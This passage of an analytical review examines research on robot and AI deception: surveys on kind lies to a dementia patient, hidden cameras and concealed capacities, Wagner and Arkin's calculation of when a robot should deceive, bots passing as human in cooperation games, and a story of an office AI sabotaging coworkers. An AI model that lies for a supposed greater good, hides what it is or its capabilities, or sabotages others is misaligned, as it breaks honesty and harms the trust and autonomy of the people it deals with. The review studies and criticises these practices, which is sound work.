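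In the filming story, Alex's robot gives no false signal beyond looking like a cleaner, whereas the camera robot in the standard example gives one by turning its head. People might have given the same rating to a camera hidden in a smoke alarm, in which case the −74.6 measures what they think of hosts who film their guests. When the team asked people which behaviour they had been rating, only 97 of the 161 explicitly named the recording.

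People do object to such recording in real life. Rosero and colleagues cite a 2022 MIT Technology Review report about Roomba robot vacuums that their manufacturer, iRobot, was using to test new software. The robots had captured images of children and of people using the toilet, contractors had labelled the images as training data, and some of the images ended up in social media groups. iRobot said the people had agreed to the image collection. They evidently still found the outcome unacceptable, which suggests that signing a user agreement is poor evidence of what people approve of.

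### Human and robot deceivers

None of the three stories had a version with a human deceiver, so they can't show whether people hold robots to a different standard. Cruz, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, using three online surveys run in early 2023. They asked 86 people about a human deceiver and 82 about a robot. The third survey, of 78 people, was also about a robot but included videos of most of the scenes.

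In each situation, the deception is meant to help someone learn. An instructor gives false encouragement to a 70-year-old learning to sort pills, a swimming teacher falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into deep water, and a player secretly lets a child or an older adult win at the board game Connect 4. Each respondent answered several questions about each situation, and the table shows the share of answers that accepted deception.

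| Situation | Human deceiver | Robot, text only | Robot, survey with videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Learning to swim | 29% | 18% | 33% |
| Game with an older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Game with a child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

People accepted deception much more in a game than where someone could be hurt, whether the deceiver was a human or a robot. Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge the two similarly, though they caution that the situations differ in other ways besides risk. The table suggests that people may be stricter with a robot that lets a child win than with a human who does. But both robot surveys used the same written description of the swimming lesson, because the survey with videos had no video of it, and acceptance was 18% in one and 33% in the other. A ten-point gap between humans and robots is therefore weak evidence that people judge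 them differently.

Respondents themselves also raised a version of Sætra's worry. Of those who rejected all deception in the swimming lesson, 38% of the group with a human teacher said the child might learn to distrust adults. In the first robot survey, a third said the child might come to distrust robots or teacher figures. Only about 5% of people in that survey worried that false encouragement over the pills would damage the older adult's trust in robots. This makes sense because a child who hits the water finds out at once that the promise was false, while the older adult may never find out. But these are adults' guesses about an imaginary child, and they don't show that a real child would distrust the next teacher.

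### Judgements after meeting a robot

People may react differently when they are the ones deceived. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025), a systematic review of human-robot interaction (HRI), excluded experiments in which participants only imagined a robot deceiving somebody else. The 16 experiments that qualified were published between 2010 and 2023 and had 2,663 participants, 1,565 of them in a single study. The experiments measured such different things that the reviewers did not combine the results statistically, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

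The research began with cheating at games. In 2010, Elaine Short and colleagues reported an experiment in which 73 students played rock-paper-scissors with a robot called Nico. Sometimes Nico misreported the result of a round, and sometimes it changed its hand after seeing the student's. Students tended to treat the false report as a mistake or a program fault, but they called the changed hand cheating and described it as deliberate. Students found both cheating versions of Nico more engaging than the honest one, though they judged the character of the hand-changing version more harshly. Those who saw the changed hand also used a higher ratio of active to passive verbs than those who heard the false report or played the honest version. Esposito and colleagues take this as a sign that these students thought Nico had a will of its own.

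Short's result matters for the erosion argument because it suggests that people sometimes explain away a robot's false statement as a bug. Someone who does this may rely on the robot less but has no reason to feel betrayed. A human opponent who kept announcing the wrong result, always in his own favour, would find it much harder to pass this off as a mistake.

Later experiments examined simulated feeling. Katie Winkle and colleagues (2021) studied an exercise robot that either said it was pleased and excited to work with the user or claimed to share the user's exercise preferences. Most participants thought the robot was not deceptive, or that it was deceptive but acceptable. Those who saw no deception often pointed out that it was a machine. This judgment is much milder than the −39.3 for the store robot's complaint of soreness. The exercise robot's enthusiasm was supposed to benefit the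 person who heard it, whereas the store robot's complaint made extra work for another worker. The difference supports the suspicion that people respond largely to a deception's purpose.

Esposito and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom studied concealment. In one of the few experiments, which had 20 participants, a robot hid how fast it could move and then suddenly sped up, and people felt outwitted. Readers of the stories condemn hidden capacities most strongly, but there is hardly any evidence on how people react when a robot actually hides something from them.

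### The ice cream trick

Turkish ice cream sellers are known for offering a customer a cone on a long rod and whisking it away several times before handing it over. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does the same with an imitation cone. They recruited 91 people and analysed results from 90, each of whom received the cone once in the ordinary way and once after a series of five tricks, in random order. The researchers told participants only that the study was about robots handing over objects.

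People rated the teasing robot as more deceptive, more enjoyable, more engaging and slightly more competent. They also rated it as less safe, reliable, transparent, benevolent and ethical, with reliability ratings falling much more than ethics ratings. The length of the routine had no detectable effect on these ratings, and whether someone grabbed the cone during the tricks did not affect how safe the robot seemed.

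A person can enjoy a deception and still trust the deceiver less, a difference that a single approval score would not show. Deception may not have caused all the losses, however. A robot that swings a rod around someone's hand is less predictable than one that holds out a cone, even if the person knows it is playing a trick. To separate the effects of deception and unpredictability, researchers could tell some participants about the tricks in advance. Kim and colleagues stress that they measured first impressions. Someone who meets the robot every day might come to see the teasing as a harmless routine, or might get sick of it.

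### What people with dementia think

The readers who approved of lying to Maria were not in her position, and it is hard to find out what people in that position would say. The 26 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed had 558 participants with dementia, but the accounts of their reactions come mostly from carers and researchers. Only seven of the papers explain how staff introduced the robot, and in four of those the staff clearly called it a robot. None of the 26 reports that anyone explained the robot to the participants afterwards. A resident who happily strokes a robot cat may be enjoying it, but she can't be said to approve of a deception that nobody has told her about.

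Some reactions were unhappy. When staff took a robot dog away to clean it and change its battery, one resident screamed and went looking for it. Others took a robot cat's meowing as a request and became distressed when they couldn't work out how to help. A comforting illusion can therefore make people feel burdened by duties towards a machine, and an observer who sees only the comfort may miss this.

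In Maria's story, the robot also has few alternatives to lying. It has to answer, because she will otherwise ask again, and it can't consult her doctor every time. A human carer might instead ask Maria to talk about her husband. Wang and colleagues describe a ranking by Rebecca Dresser that starts with distraction and redirection of this kind and treats outright lies as a last resort. Readers might have approved less of the lie if the story had included this gentler option.

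Wang and colleagues do not think every lifelike response is a problem. Some residents seemed to choose whether to play along with a robot as if it were a cat, and the team sees this choice as a way for residents to keep their autonomy. The team is concerned about people who take part in the fiction without knowing it is one. It argues that using a robot might be justified even then if the therapeutic benefits greatly exceeded the ethical risks, but it leaves open who should decide this and whose interests might influence the decision.

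### Approval, permissibility and repetition

Some researchers hope to use such findings to design deceptive robots that people will accept. Cruz and colleagues offer their data for this purpose, but say they are not necessarily claiming that robots may ethically deceive people. The organisers of a robotics workshop, described in *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026), want to develop ethically acceptable deceptive behaviours that respect the autonomy of older people, patients and children.

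Whether most people approve of a deception doesn't settle whether it is permissible. They might approve of one because it harms somebody else, or disapprove of a harmless one because they find it creepy. Approval counts for more when it comes from the person deceived. A customer who knows the ice cream trick and queues for it anyway has accepted the teasing, so the seller doesn't wrong her. Maria can no longer give this kind of consent, but she could have said early in her illness whether she would want such lies, and her answer would matter more than the average rating from 169 strangers.

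Even if the lie to Maria is permissible, routinely telling such lies may have effects that no single case reveals. Suppose 100 residents of a care home ask a robot whether their husband or wife is coming today, and 40 of the spouses are. If the robot comforts everyone by saying yes, it is right 40% of the time, no better than a resident could have guessed without asking. The 40 who heard the truth have lost a reliable source of information, although the robot never lied to them. Relatives who know about the practice may also start to doubt the robot when it says their mother has eaten. Rosero's readers saw only Maria's case, in which the lie had none of these effects.

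One experiment in the systematic review suggests that people judge a particular case of robot deception differently from the general practice. Marynel Vázquez and colleagues (2011) had 24 students play a game with a robot referee that secretly evened out the wins. When the students later learned of this, they were more accepting of lying by that robot than by robots in general, and the deception did not put them off playing again.

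Disapproval of a deception is also a poor guide to its effect on a society. People who condemn the filming may blame one landlord and go on trusting everyone else, and strong disapproval may keep such filming rare by deterring companies. People object less to a kind lie, so it is more likely to become a standard feature of care robots. The more common such lies become, the less anyone can rely on a robot's reassurance.

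## The case that some deception helps people cooperate

Some philosophers and engineers argue that social robots need to be able to deceive, because a robot that never softened the truth might be hard to live with. Experimenters have also found that people sometimes cooperate more with a liar, or with a machine that hides that it is a machine. If these gains last, they are evidence against Sætra's prediction that deception will weaken cooperation.

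### Why a tactful robot might need to mislead

Isaac and Bridewell, whose account of deception Danaher adapted, argue for deceptive robots in a chapter called *White Lies and Silver Tongues*. In a feature on the chapter, Gizmodo describes Bridewell as a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory and Isaac as a lecturer in mind and cognition at the University of Edinburgh.

As Danaher explains it, Isaac and Bridewell's argument begins with the shared expectations, or standing norms, that govern a conversation. In the best-known list of these, by the philosopher Paul Grice, speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more, say what is true, stay on the subject and be clear. These rules help people exchange truths, but people also talk to be polite or to get on with each other. Isaac and Bridewell imagine a friend who asks for an opinion of his poem and is told "you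 must have put a lot of work into it". The answer is evasive, but they think it stays within the norms of a conversation between friends.

Breaking the norms counts as deception only if it serves an ulterior motive. A speaker can deceive by lying, by paltering (distracting someone with an irrelevant truth), or by talking without caring whether what he says is true, perhaps to flatter his audience. A shop robot would be paltering if it answered a customer's question about how long a battery lasts by truthfully saying that the battery comes in four colours.

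Some ulterior motives are good enough to justify breaking the norms. Danaher's example is a person who lies to Nazi officials about the Jews hiding in her basement. He adds that people constantly flatter each other and withhold opinions, which helps them form alliances and coordinate. Isaac and Bridewell conclude that a robot meant to fit into human society must be able to do the same, and they count fitting in smoothly among the greater goods that can justify deception.

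Their examples support a weaker conclusion. The answer about the poem isn't deceptive by their own definition, so a robot could be tactful in this way without deceiving anyone. The basement case shows that a robot should perhaps be able to lie in an emergency, but people don't need that exception to get along with colleagues. The disputed cases fall between these two, such as the robot that told Maria her dead husband would be home soon. Judging them depends on who decides what counts as a greater good, and in practice that will often be the company that sells the robot.

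Sætra could also accept their rule. If deceptive robots damage trust among people generally, that damage must be counted when judging the greater good, and many deceptions that look harmless one at a time would not satisfy the rule.

Danaher cites studies by Malle, Voiklis and others in which people gave more weight to the consequences of an action when judging robots than when judging humans. He suggests that people may therefore expect robots to lie for a good cause. The surveys by Cruz and colleagues give this little support, since respondents accepted helpful deception from a robot no more readily than from a human.

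### A robot that calculates when to deceive

Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, tried to turn the decision into a calculation. They define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit whoever sends it, and derive two conditions from this:

- **Interdependence.** The robot's results must depend on what the other party does, or it would gain nothing by fooling them.
- **Conflict.** The two parties' interests must conflict, or the truth would serve the robot just as well.

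The robot represents its situation as a table of payoffs, like the one for the prisoner's dilemma, and uses it to score how much the parties depend on each other and how far their interests agree. It considers deception only if the score for interdependence is above 0.49 and the score for agreement is below −0.33, on a scale from −1 (opposed interests) to 1 (shared interests). Wagner and Arkin applied this test to several standard situations.

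| Situation | Interdependence | Agreement of interests | Deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, such as playing on the same team | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive, such as poker | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust, such as lending a friend money | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |

They also generated 1,000 situations with random payoffs, of which 191 met both conditions. A simulated robot that deceived in those 191 earned significantly more than one that never deceived, even if a fifth of its deceptions failed.

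Wagner and Arkin had a robot play hide-and-seek to find out how it could deceive. In a simulation, the hider chose one of three corridors and left a false trail of heat, sound or tracks. It escaped 78% of the time when it knew nothing about the seeker's sensors and 95% when it knew all of them. A seeker that guessed would miss it 67% of the time. Wagner and Arkin then used two small wheeled robots. The hider drove towards one hiding place, knocked over coloured markers on the way, and turned off to another. It escaped in 15 of 20 trials.

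That total is not impressive, because a seeker that guessed would have missed the hider in about 13 of 20 trials. But all five failures came when the hider knocked over the wrong markers or none. In the 13 trials in which it left the trail it intended, the seeker went to the wrong place every time, which would happen by guessing only about once in 200 such sets of trials. So the false trail worked well, and the failures came from the robot's driving.

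The test itself is less convincing as a guide for social robots. It recommends deception in the prisoner's dilemma, where a robot gets its best result in a single game by persuading its partner that it will cooperate and then defecting. If the game is repeated, this invites retaliation. Wagner and Arkin deliberately excluded repetition so that their players could not learn from earlier rounds, and they counted only the deceiver's benefit.

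The test also works badly for kind lies. Maria and her robot both want her to be calm, so their interests agree and the test rules out deception. Wagner and Arkin suggest that a rescue robot may need to deceive a panicking victim to get his cooperation, but both want the victim to survive, so the test rules out that lie too. To allow it, the test would have to measure the victim's interests by what he wants at that moment, not by what is good for him, and it would then also allow a robot to deceive anyone who disagreed with it. The test does suit the paper's running example, in which a military robot hides from soldiers overrunning its base. Wagner and Arkin ask professional societies to discuss what rules should constrain the designers of deceptive robots.

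### Kind lies and two sorts of trust

The evidence that kind lies can increase trust comes from experiments on people. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, argue that earlier researchers found deception harmful largely because they had studied selfish lies. (This is Emma Levine, not the Timothy Levine who proposed truth-default theory.)

In their first experiment, a sender saw that a simulated coin had landed on heads and reported the result to a receiver, who then had to pick heads or tails. If the receiver picked correctly, the sender got $2 and the receiver got nothing. If the receiver picked wrongly, the sender got $1.75 and the receiver got $1. A sender who lied therefore gave up 25 cents so that the receiver could have a dollar. The 121 participants all played the receiver and learned about these payoffs only after choosing. Each then got $1, which they could keep or pass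 to the same sender. A dollar passed on became $3, and the sender could return half of this or keep it all.

Among participants whose sender had lied, 56% passed the dollar on, compared with 32% of those whose sender had told the truth. The participants who were lied to knew it, and rated the liars as more deceptive but also kinder. The effect did not depend on gratitude, since people in a second experiment also trusted the kind liar more, by 39% to 21%, when the lie had been told to somebody else. People also trusted liars more when the lie benefited both sides.

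But in these comparisons, the honest sender was also the selfish one. Another experiment, with 312 people, separated honesty from kindness by reversing the payoffs for some senders.

| | Told the truth | Lied |
|---|---|---|
| Sender acted selfishly | 26% passed money | 24% passed money |
| Sender acted kindly | 47% passed money | 48% passed money |

Kindness nearly doubled the share of people who passed money. Lying had no detectable effect on that share, though people said they trusted liars slightly less. So a robot that could help someone equally well by telling the truth would gain nothing by lying.

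The last experiment is the most relevant to the erosion argument. Levine and Schweitzer showed 457 people how a sender had behaved with four earlier partners. The sender had either told kind lies every time or told the truth every time, even when it hurt both sides. Some participants then played the money game, in which 57% trusted the kind liar and 40% trusted the truth-teller. Others played a new game, in which the partner reported whether the amount of money in a jar was odd or even and would gain if the participant believed a false report. Participants won $1.50 if they relied on a true report and nothing if they relied on a false one. If they paid to check the report, they got $1 either way. In this game, 57% relied on the truth-teller's report and 37% on the kind liar's.

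So people expected the kind liar to treat them well, but they did not take the liar's word. Perret and colleagues define trust as checking a partner less often, and by that definition the kind liar lost trust. In the simple society that Bernard Williams imagines, people would welcome such a person as a neighbour but would have trouble relying on their reports as a lookout.

Whether robots would get this benefit is also uncertain. The participants knew every payoff, so they could see that the lie was kind and what it cost the liar. A robot's owner seldom knows who benefits from its lies. In another of these experiments, people said they trusted a selfish liar even less than an equally selfish person who was honest. If owners suspect that a robot's reassurance is meant to keep them subscribing, they may react to it as a selfish lie even when it helps them.

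### Bots that pass as human

Google Duplex, a voice assistant that could phone a restaurant and book a table, used "ums" and "ahs" to sound human. Critics called it deceitful, and Google said it would make Duplex identify itself. This led Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues to test whether machines get more cooperation by hiding what they are. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019) reports their experiment, one of the first on the question.

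The researchers recruited 698 people online, each of whom played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. Of these, 348 played with a bot and 350 with another person. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a bot or a person, and lied to the other half. This design separates the effect of how the partner plays from the effect of what people believe the partner to be.

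The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives an occasional lapse and punishes prolonged defection. People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. The gap developed during the game because cooperation between two people tended to decline, while the bot kept its partner's cooperation steady.

People cooperated less with a partner they believed was a bot, even if it was really a person. The difference was significant in the second and third rounds, whatever the partner had done so far, but not in the first. A bot that passed as human received more cooperation than an acknowledged human. Disclosing that it was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, so that it received less than an acknowledged human, at least until cooperation between people had declined to about the same level late in the game.

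Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried an honest remedy. They told another 190 people that they were playing a bot and that, according to the data, people did better if they treated it like a human. They behaved much like those who had not received the advice. One sentence of advice was therefore not enough, but a longer explanation or a practice game might work better.

The bot's own algorithm may cause part of the drop in cooperation that follows disclosure. S++ keeps a running estimate of how many points it will earn. The estimate starts at the level of mutual cooperation and drops when the bot earns less than that, which makes the algorithm less likely to seek mutual cooperation. It dropped further when people knew they were playing a bot, so their early reluctance to cooperate probably made the bot less cooperative, which gave them more reason to be reluctant. A bot designed to allow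 for this early reluctance might lose less cooperation by being honest. The experiment can't show how much less, because it tested only one algorithm.

People who cooperated more tended to earn more, whether their partner was a bot or a human, so the extra cooperation probably benefited them. But S++ is a fairly well-behaved partner, and the same disguise would also help a bot designed to win people's cooperation and then exploit it.

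### Later experiments with language models

Two newer experiments used language models. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of three partners. The researchers told them that one partner was a human, one was a program following fixed rules and one was a language model. All three were in fact OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. To keep up the pretence, an experimenter sat in a second glass-walled room and entered the moves on a laptop.

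People cooperated 54.0% of the time with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program and 47.7% with the acknowledged language model. Cooperation was thus between six and seven percentage points lower when people believed their partner was a machine. Most participants used language models nearly every day, so familiarity evidently had not removed the gap.

However, the 15 men and the 15 women differed greatly. The men cooperated 58% of the time with the supposed human and 42% with the supposed rule-based program. The overall averages imply that the women cooperated slightly more with the supposed program than with the supposed human. With groups this small, the difference may not be replicated, but it is a reason not to assume that the penalty applies to people in general.

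In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues studied closeness rather than cooperation itself. Their 492 participants, all students at German universities, exchanged written answers with an unseen partner, some to small-talk questions and others to more personal ones. The team had collected the partner's answers in advance, either from real people or from Google's language model PaLM 2, and added random delays so that the exchange would seem live. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures that showed two circles overlapping to different degrees.

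When participants believed the partner was human and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the language model (4.48 on average) than to the real people (3.85). Small talk produced no significant difference. In a second study, which used only personal questions, participants who thought they were dealing with an AI felt less close to their partner, whoever had written the answers. Their closeness still rose by about 1.0 points during the conversation, compared with 1.2 under the human label, so honesty reduced the gain in closeness but left most of it.

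The language model seems to have succeeded by giving more personal answers. They contained more words about the self, emotions and other people than the real students' answers did, and participants felt closer to partners who wrote this way and disclosed slightly more about themselves in return. But the model was answering as students it had invented, so the personal details it gave were fictional, while those the participants gave were presumably mostly true. A company could use this imbalance to collect personal information.

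The study doesn't show that closeness leads to cooperation. Kleinert and colleagues also had participants play a money game like Levine and Schweitzer's, but they dropped it from the analysis because nearly half the participants handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups. The comparison between human and machine also used only six sets of human answers and six machine-written characters.

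The partners in these three experiments were software, people at a distance, or text on a screen, not robots. Passing as human is easy in those settings, but a social robot in someone's living room usually can't do it, so it can't get the ten-point gain from disguise. The closest equivalent may be a robot that hides who is controlling it. People might cooperate more if they thought a human operator was speaking through it, and a company could encourage that belief. These experiments give no direct evidence that deception helps people cooperate with robots that nobody mistakes for human.

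### Agreeing in advance to be fooled

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues say that the people who deal with bots must decide whether the bots may hide what they are, since anything else would violate those people's autonomy and dignity. But people can't decide this case by case, because a bot that asks for permission to pass as human has already revealed that it is a bot. To allow the deception, people would have to agree in advance to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in certain circumstances.

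They compare this to blind auditions, in which musicians play out of sight of the jury. Major orchestras adopted these mainly to stop juries from discriminating against women, and they also helped orchestras choose better players. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge that blind auditions serve both fairness and efficiency, whereas a disguised bot may gain efficiency by sacrificing respect for the person it deals with.

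Blind auditions and drug trials also differ from the bot experiment because the people in them consent to being ignorant and form no false belief. A jury facing a screen knows that it doesn't know who is playing, and patients in a drug trial agree to take either the drug or a placebo without knowing which. In the bot experiment, the team told participants outright that their partner was human. The experiment had no group comparable to a blind audition, in which people were told that their partner might be either a human or a bot.

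People who have really agreed to let bots pass as human know that bots may do so. They will remember this the next time a stranger calls, and will be somewhat less confident that they are talking to a person. The disguise depends on that confidence. A company can avoid the problem by hiding the policy in its terms of service, where few customers will notice it, but then customers have not consented in any sense that answers the worry about autonomy.

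Consent to a policy also has to cover everyone the bots deal with. A restaurant worker who answers a call from a booking assistant isn't its customer and hasn't agreed to the policy. A majority vote wouldn't solve this, since the worker may have voted against it. A register of people willing to be fooled would respect individual choice better, but the people on it would know that any caller might be a machine. Laws that require bots to identify themselves rule the policy out.

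The problem is less serious for deceptions that do not depend on disguise. If Maria had agreed early in her illness to be told comforting lies, she might have forgotten agreeing by the time they began, so her consent could be informed without spoiling the effect. A healthy adult could agree to let a robot coach exaggerate his progress, but he would probably start to discount its praise.

### Who pays for the extra cooperation

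Someone who accepts Sætra's argument can grant all of these results and reply that the experimenters measured the benefit of deception but not the harm. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, each person took part in a single session with a single partner, and the extra cooperation appeared within that session. Any loss of trust would appear later, when people had learned that such partners may be bots, and it would affect whoever they dealt with next.

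An example with invented figures shows how the gain could disappear. Suppose people cooperate 50% of the time with a partner they know is human and 40% with one they know is a bot, a gap like the one in the experiment. Suppose also that 20% of partners are bots, and that people who are unsure whether their partner is a bot reduce their cooperation in proportion to the chance that it is.

| | Cooperation with humans | Cooperation with bots | Average |
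|---|---|---|---|
| Bots disclose what they are | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| Bots pass as human and nobody suspects | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bots pass as human and everyone knows how common they are | 48% | 48% | 48% |

The experiment compared the first two rows. Disguise raises cooperation with bots by ten points and doesn't change cooperation with humans, so average cooperation rises. In the third row, people have learned how common disguised bots are, and the average returns to its level under disclosure. Cooperation with bots is still eight points higher than under disclosure, but cooperation with humans is two points lower, and since there are four humans for each bot, the losses cancel the gain. They cancel whatever the share of bots.

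The result depends on how people respond to doubt. If they ignore a one-in-five chance that the partner is a bot, some of the gain survives. If slight suspicion stops them cooperating, disguise leaves average cooperation lower than disclosure would. The experiment does support one part of the example, because people who wrongly believed that a human partner was a bot cooperated less with that person, so honest strangers lose cooperation when they are suspected of being machines.

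Someone who defends disguising bots could answer that people might never find out, or that finding out might improve their opinion of bots. Learning that a reliable partner was a machine gives a person a reason to give the next machine a chance. People who knew from the start that they were playing a bot did not lose their prejudice over 50 rounds, but people who find out after a successful partnership might react differently. The experiments do not settle this. Kleinert and colleagues told their participants the truth by email two weeks after they finished collecting data, so they did not measure how people reacted.

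Even if researchers did follow people into their next encounters, they could easily miss a loss large enough to matter. An extra ten percentage points of cooperation over 50 rounds comes to five more cooperative moves. If the person later discovers the trick and becomes one percentage point less cooperative with everyone else, that loss cancels the gain after 500 more rounds. To detect a one-point drop, a standard experiment would need about 10,000 people in each group if individual cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 25 points. That is over 50 times as many as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had in each of their groups.

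## Whether distrust spreads from robots to people

Sætra predicts that deceptive robots will make people trust one another less. To test this directly, researchers would have a robot deceive some people and then have them play a trust game with a human stranger. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, but researchers have studied parts of the process, including whether distrust spreads from a deceptive robot to other robots and whether it extends to people.

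Most of the work on trust among people concerns the effects of AI's presence rather than of deception. People often behave differently when they know or suspect that AI is involved, even if it has told them nothing false. This change in behavior supports Sætra's argument only if deception would have a similar effect.

### Trust in the robot that lied

A robot that deceives people usually loses some of their trust, even when they enjoy the deception, as with the ice cream trick that Kim and colleagues studied. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers and colleagues tested whether a robot can win back trust after a more serious lie. In a driving simulation, participants had to get a friend to hospital in an emergency. A robot assistant told them its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When they arrived, they learned there had been no police.

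The robot then either did not mention the lie or apologised in one of four ways. In three of the apologies it admitted the deception, adding an emotional plea for forgiveness in one and an explanation of why it had lied in another. In the fourth it said only "I am sorry". None fully restored trust, but the bare apology did best. Rogers and colleagues suggest that people tend to take a robot's false statement for a malfunction, and that an apology without an admission does not correct that impression. When the robot admitted the lie, explaining its reasons worked best.

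Similarly among humans, Peter Kim and colleagues found in 2004 that people accused of incompetence regained more trust by apologising, but people accused of dishonesty regained more by denying it. An apology suggests that the person will take more care, which helps after a mistake, but after a lie it confirms that they lie. A manufacturer therefore has an incentive to present its robot's lies as bugs, which is a further deception. Customers who believe this have less reason to feel betrayed, so the damage to trust in general is probably smaller.

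Trust is harder to restore when a robot repeatedly lets people down. *When Robots Say No*, a 2025 paper on explanations and trust, describes an experiment in which Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations after repeated violations. None fully restored trust, although the violations may have followed one another too quickly for it to recover. Much of this research concerns mishaps, so it applies more to unreliable robots than to lying ones.

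When a robot lies to people and they stop believing it, they have learned something true about the robot. Their distrust becomes a social problem only when they extend it to robots or people who have done nothing to deserve it.

### From one robot to robots in general

A gambling experiment provides some evidence that people extend distrust of one robot to other robots. In *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025), 48 people played "Find the Lady", in which a player tries to pick the ace from three shuffled cards. Each participant played with two small robots that looked like desk lamps and communicated only by moving. One robot, the Dealer, appeared to shuffle the cards and played against the participant. The other, the Advisor, pressed a button to recommend a card and bobbed cheerfully when the participant won.

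The Advisor was right in each of the first nine rounds, and nearly everyone followed its advice and built up a pile of chocolate coins. The tenth round was double or nothing. The Advisor was right again for 24 participants but recommended the wrong card to the other 24, after which the two robots turned towards each other and celebrated.

The group that received the false tip afterwards had more negative attitudes to robots in general on all three parts of a standard questionnaire, which cover interacting with robots, robots' influence on society, and emotions in dealing with robots. Judging from the test statistics, the gaps were about one standard deviation on the first two parts and 0.6 on the third. In interviews, 18 members of this group discussed the robots' intentions. Sixteen thought the robots had plotted to deceive them, and two thought the Advisor had made a mistake. One participant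 said they would keep in mind that they "might get played" in future dealings with robots.

Students who heard the robot Nico misreport a result at rock-paper-scissors tended to attribute it to a fault. The lamps' joint celebration probably made that explanation harder to believe. It also makes the cause of the negative attitudes harder to identify, because only one group received a false tip, lost its winnings and watched two robots celebrate. People might think worse of robots after losing everything because of a robot's honest mistake. The other group had also just won ten rounds with a robot's help, and some members said this had made them trust robots more, so part of the gap may come from their improved opinion. A third group that lost through an obvious malfunction would have helped to separate the effect of deception from the effect of loss.

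The sample was small, and participants answered the questionnaire right after the game. Heimann Saadon and colleagues say the effect may be temporary and that researchers should test it again once people have calmed down. They did balance the groups on attitudes measured a few days earlier, so a prior difference between them is unlikely to explain the result.

The effect on general attitudes was clearer than the effect on attitudes towards the Advisor. This is puzzling, because if distrust spreads from the Advisor, one would expect it to be strongest towards the Advisor itself. The misled group did rate the Advisor as less competent. For the difference in warmth, the paper gives a *p*-value of .05, but a conventional two-sided test with its *t* value of 1.8 gives about .08. The two effects can only be roughly compared because the ratings come from different questionnaires, but the discrepancy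 is a reason to want a larger replication.

Larger studies also suggest that people readily generalise from one machine to others. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), people read about an office assistant that installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The software disrupted other people's work, and many of them got into trouble for poor performance. In a neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary software and the day passed normally.

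In the first study (720 participants), the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. Misconduct by either one lowered readers' opinion of that kind of assistant as a group, about equally for both. In the second (684 participants), the assistant had a name, Ezal, and readers gave their opinion of AIs and humans in general. The AI's misconduct still lowered their opinion of AIs, but the human's no longer lowered their opinion of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. They also cite 13 experiments by Chiara Longoni and colleagues, in which people generalised more from an AI's failure in a government welfare programme than from a human's.

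This is bad for makers of honest robots, but somewhat reassuring about trust among people. If one human's misconduct doesn't lower readers' opinion of humanity, a machine's misconduct seems even less likely to do so. Sætra could still be right, however, because in the first study a human assistant's misconduct did lower readers' opinion of other human assistants. People may distrust anyone they group with the offender. Patients deceived by a robot carer might then distrust human carers too, if they thought of both mainly as carers. Manoli and colleagues' participants only read about sabotage in somebody else's office, so the studies can't show whether people who have been deceived themselves generalise in the same way.

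### When ChatGPT decides for a partner

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on how people treat one another when AI is involved. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five two-person games for money and 647 tried to tell human decisions from machine ones. ChatGPT could decide for one player in each pair, but that player still received the winnings, so anyone who was less generous to ChatGPT left a person with less money.

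Some players made two decisions in each game, one in case their partner was deciding and one in case ChatGPT was. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), reports the results for each game. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player might not. In the coordination game, players try to choose the same option as their partner.

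| Decision | When a human decides for the partner | When ChatGPT decides | Loss in average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the partner in a trust game | 73% | 62% | 3.5% |
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 49% | 3.2% |
| Cooperating in the stag hunt | 77% | 70% | 7.4% |
| Choosing the most popular option in the coordination game | 69% | 60% | 8.7% |

The last column compares pairs of players who treat each other as ChatGPT with pairs who treat each other as human. The fifth game was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The loss in that game was 10%, and the average over all five games was 6%. Experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the losses.

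ChatGPT did not deceive anybody in this experiment, so the losses came from knowing that a machine was deciding. They disappeared when partners could hand their decisions to ChatGPT without the other player finding out which ones. Partners did so 42% of the time, compared with 38% when the other player would find out. Players who did not know who was deciding treated their partners about as well as players who knew they faced a human, scoring 0.71 and 0.69 respectively on a combined index of decisions that benefit both sides.

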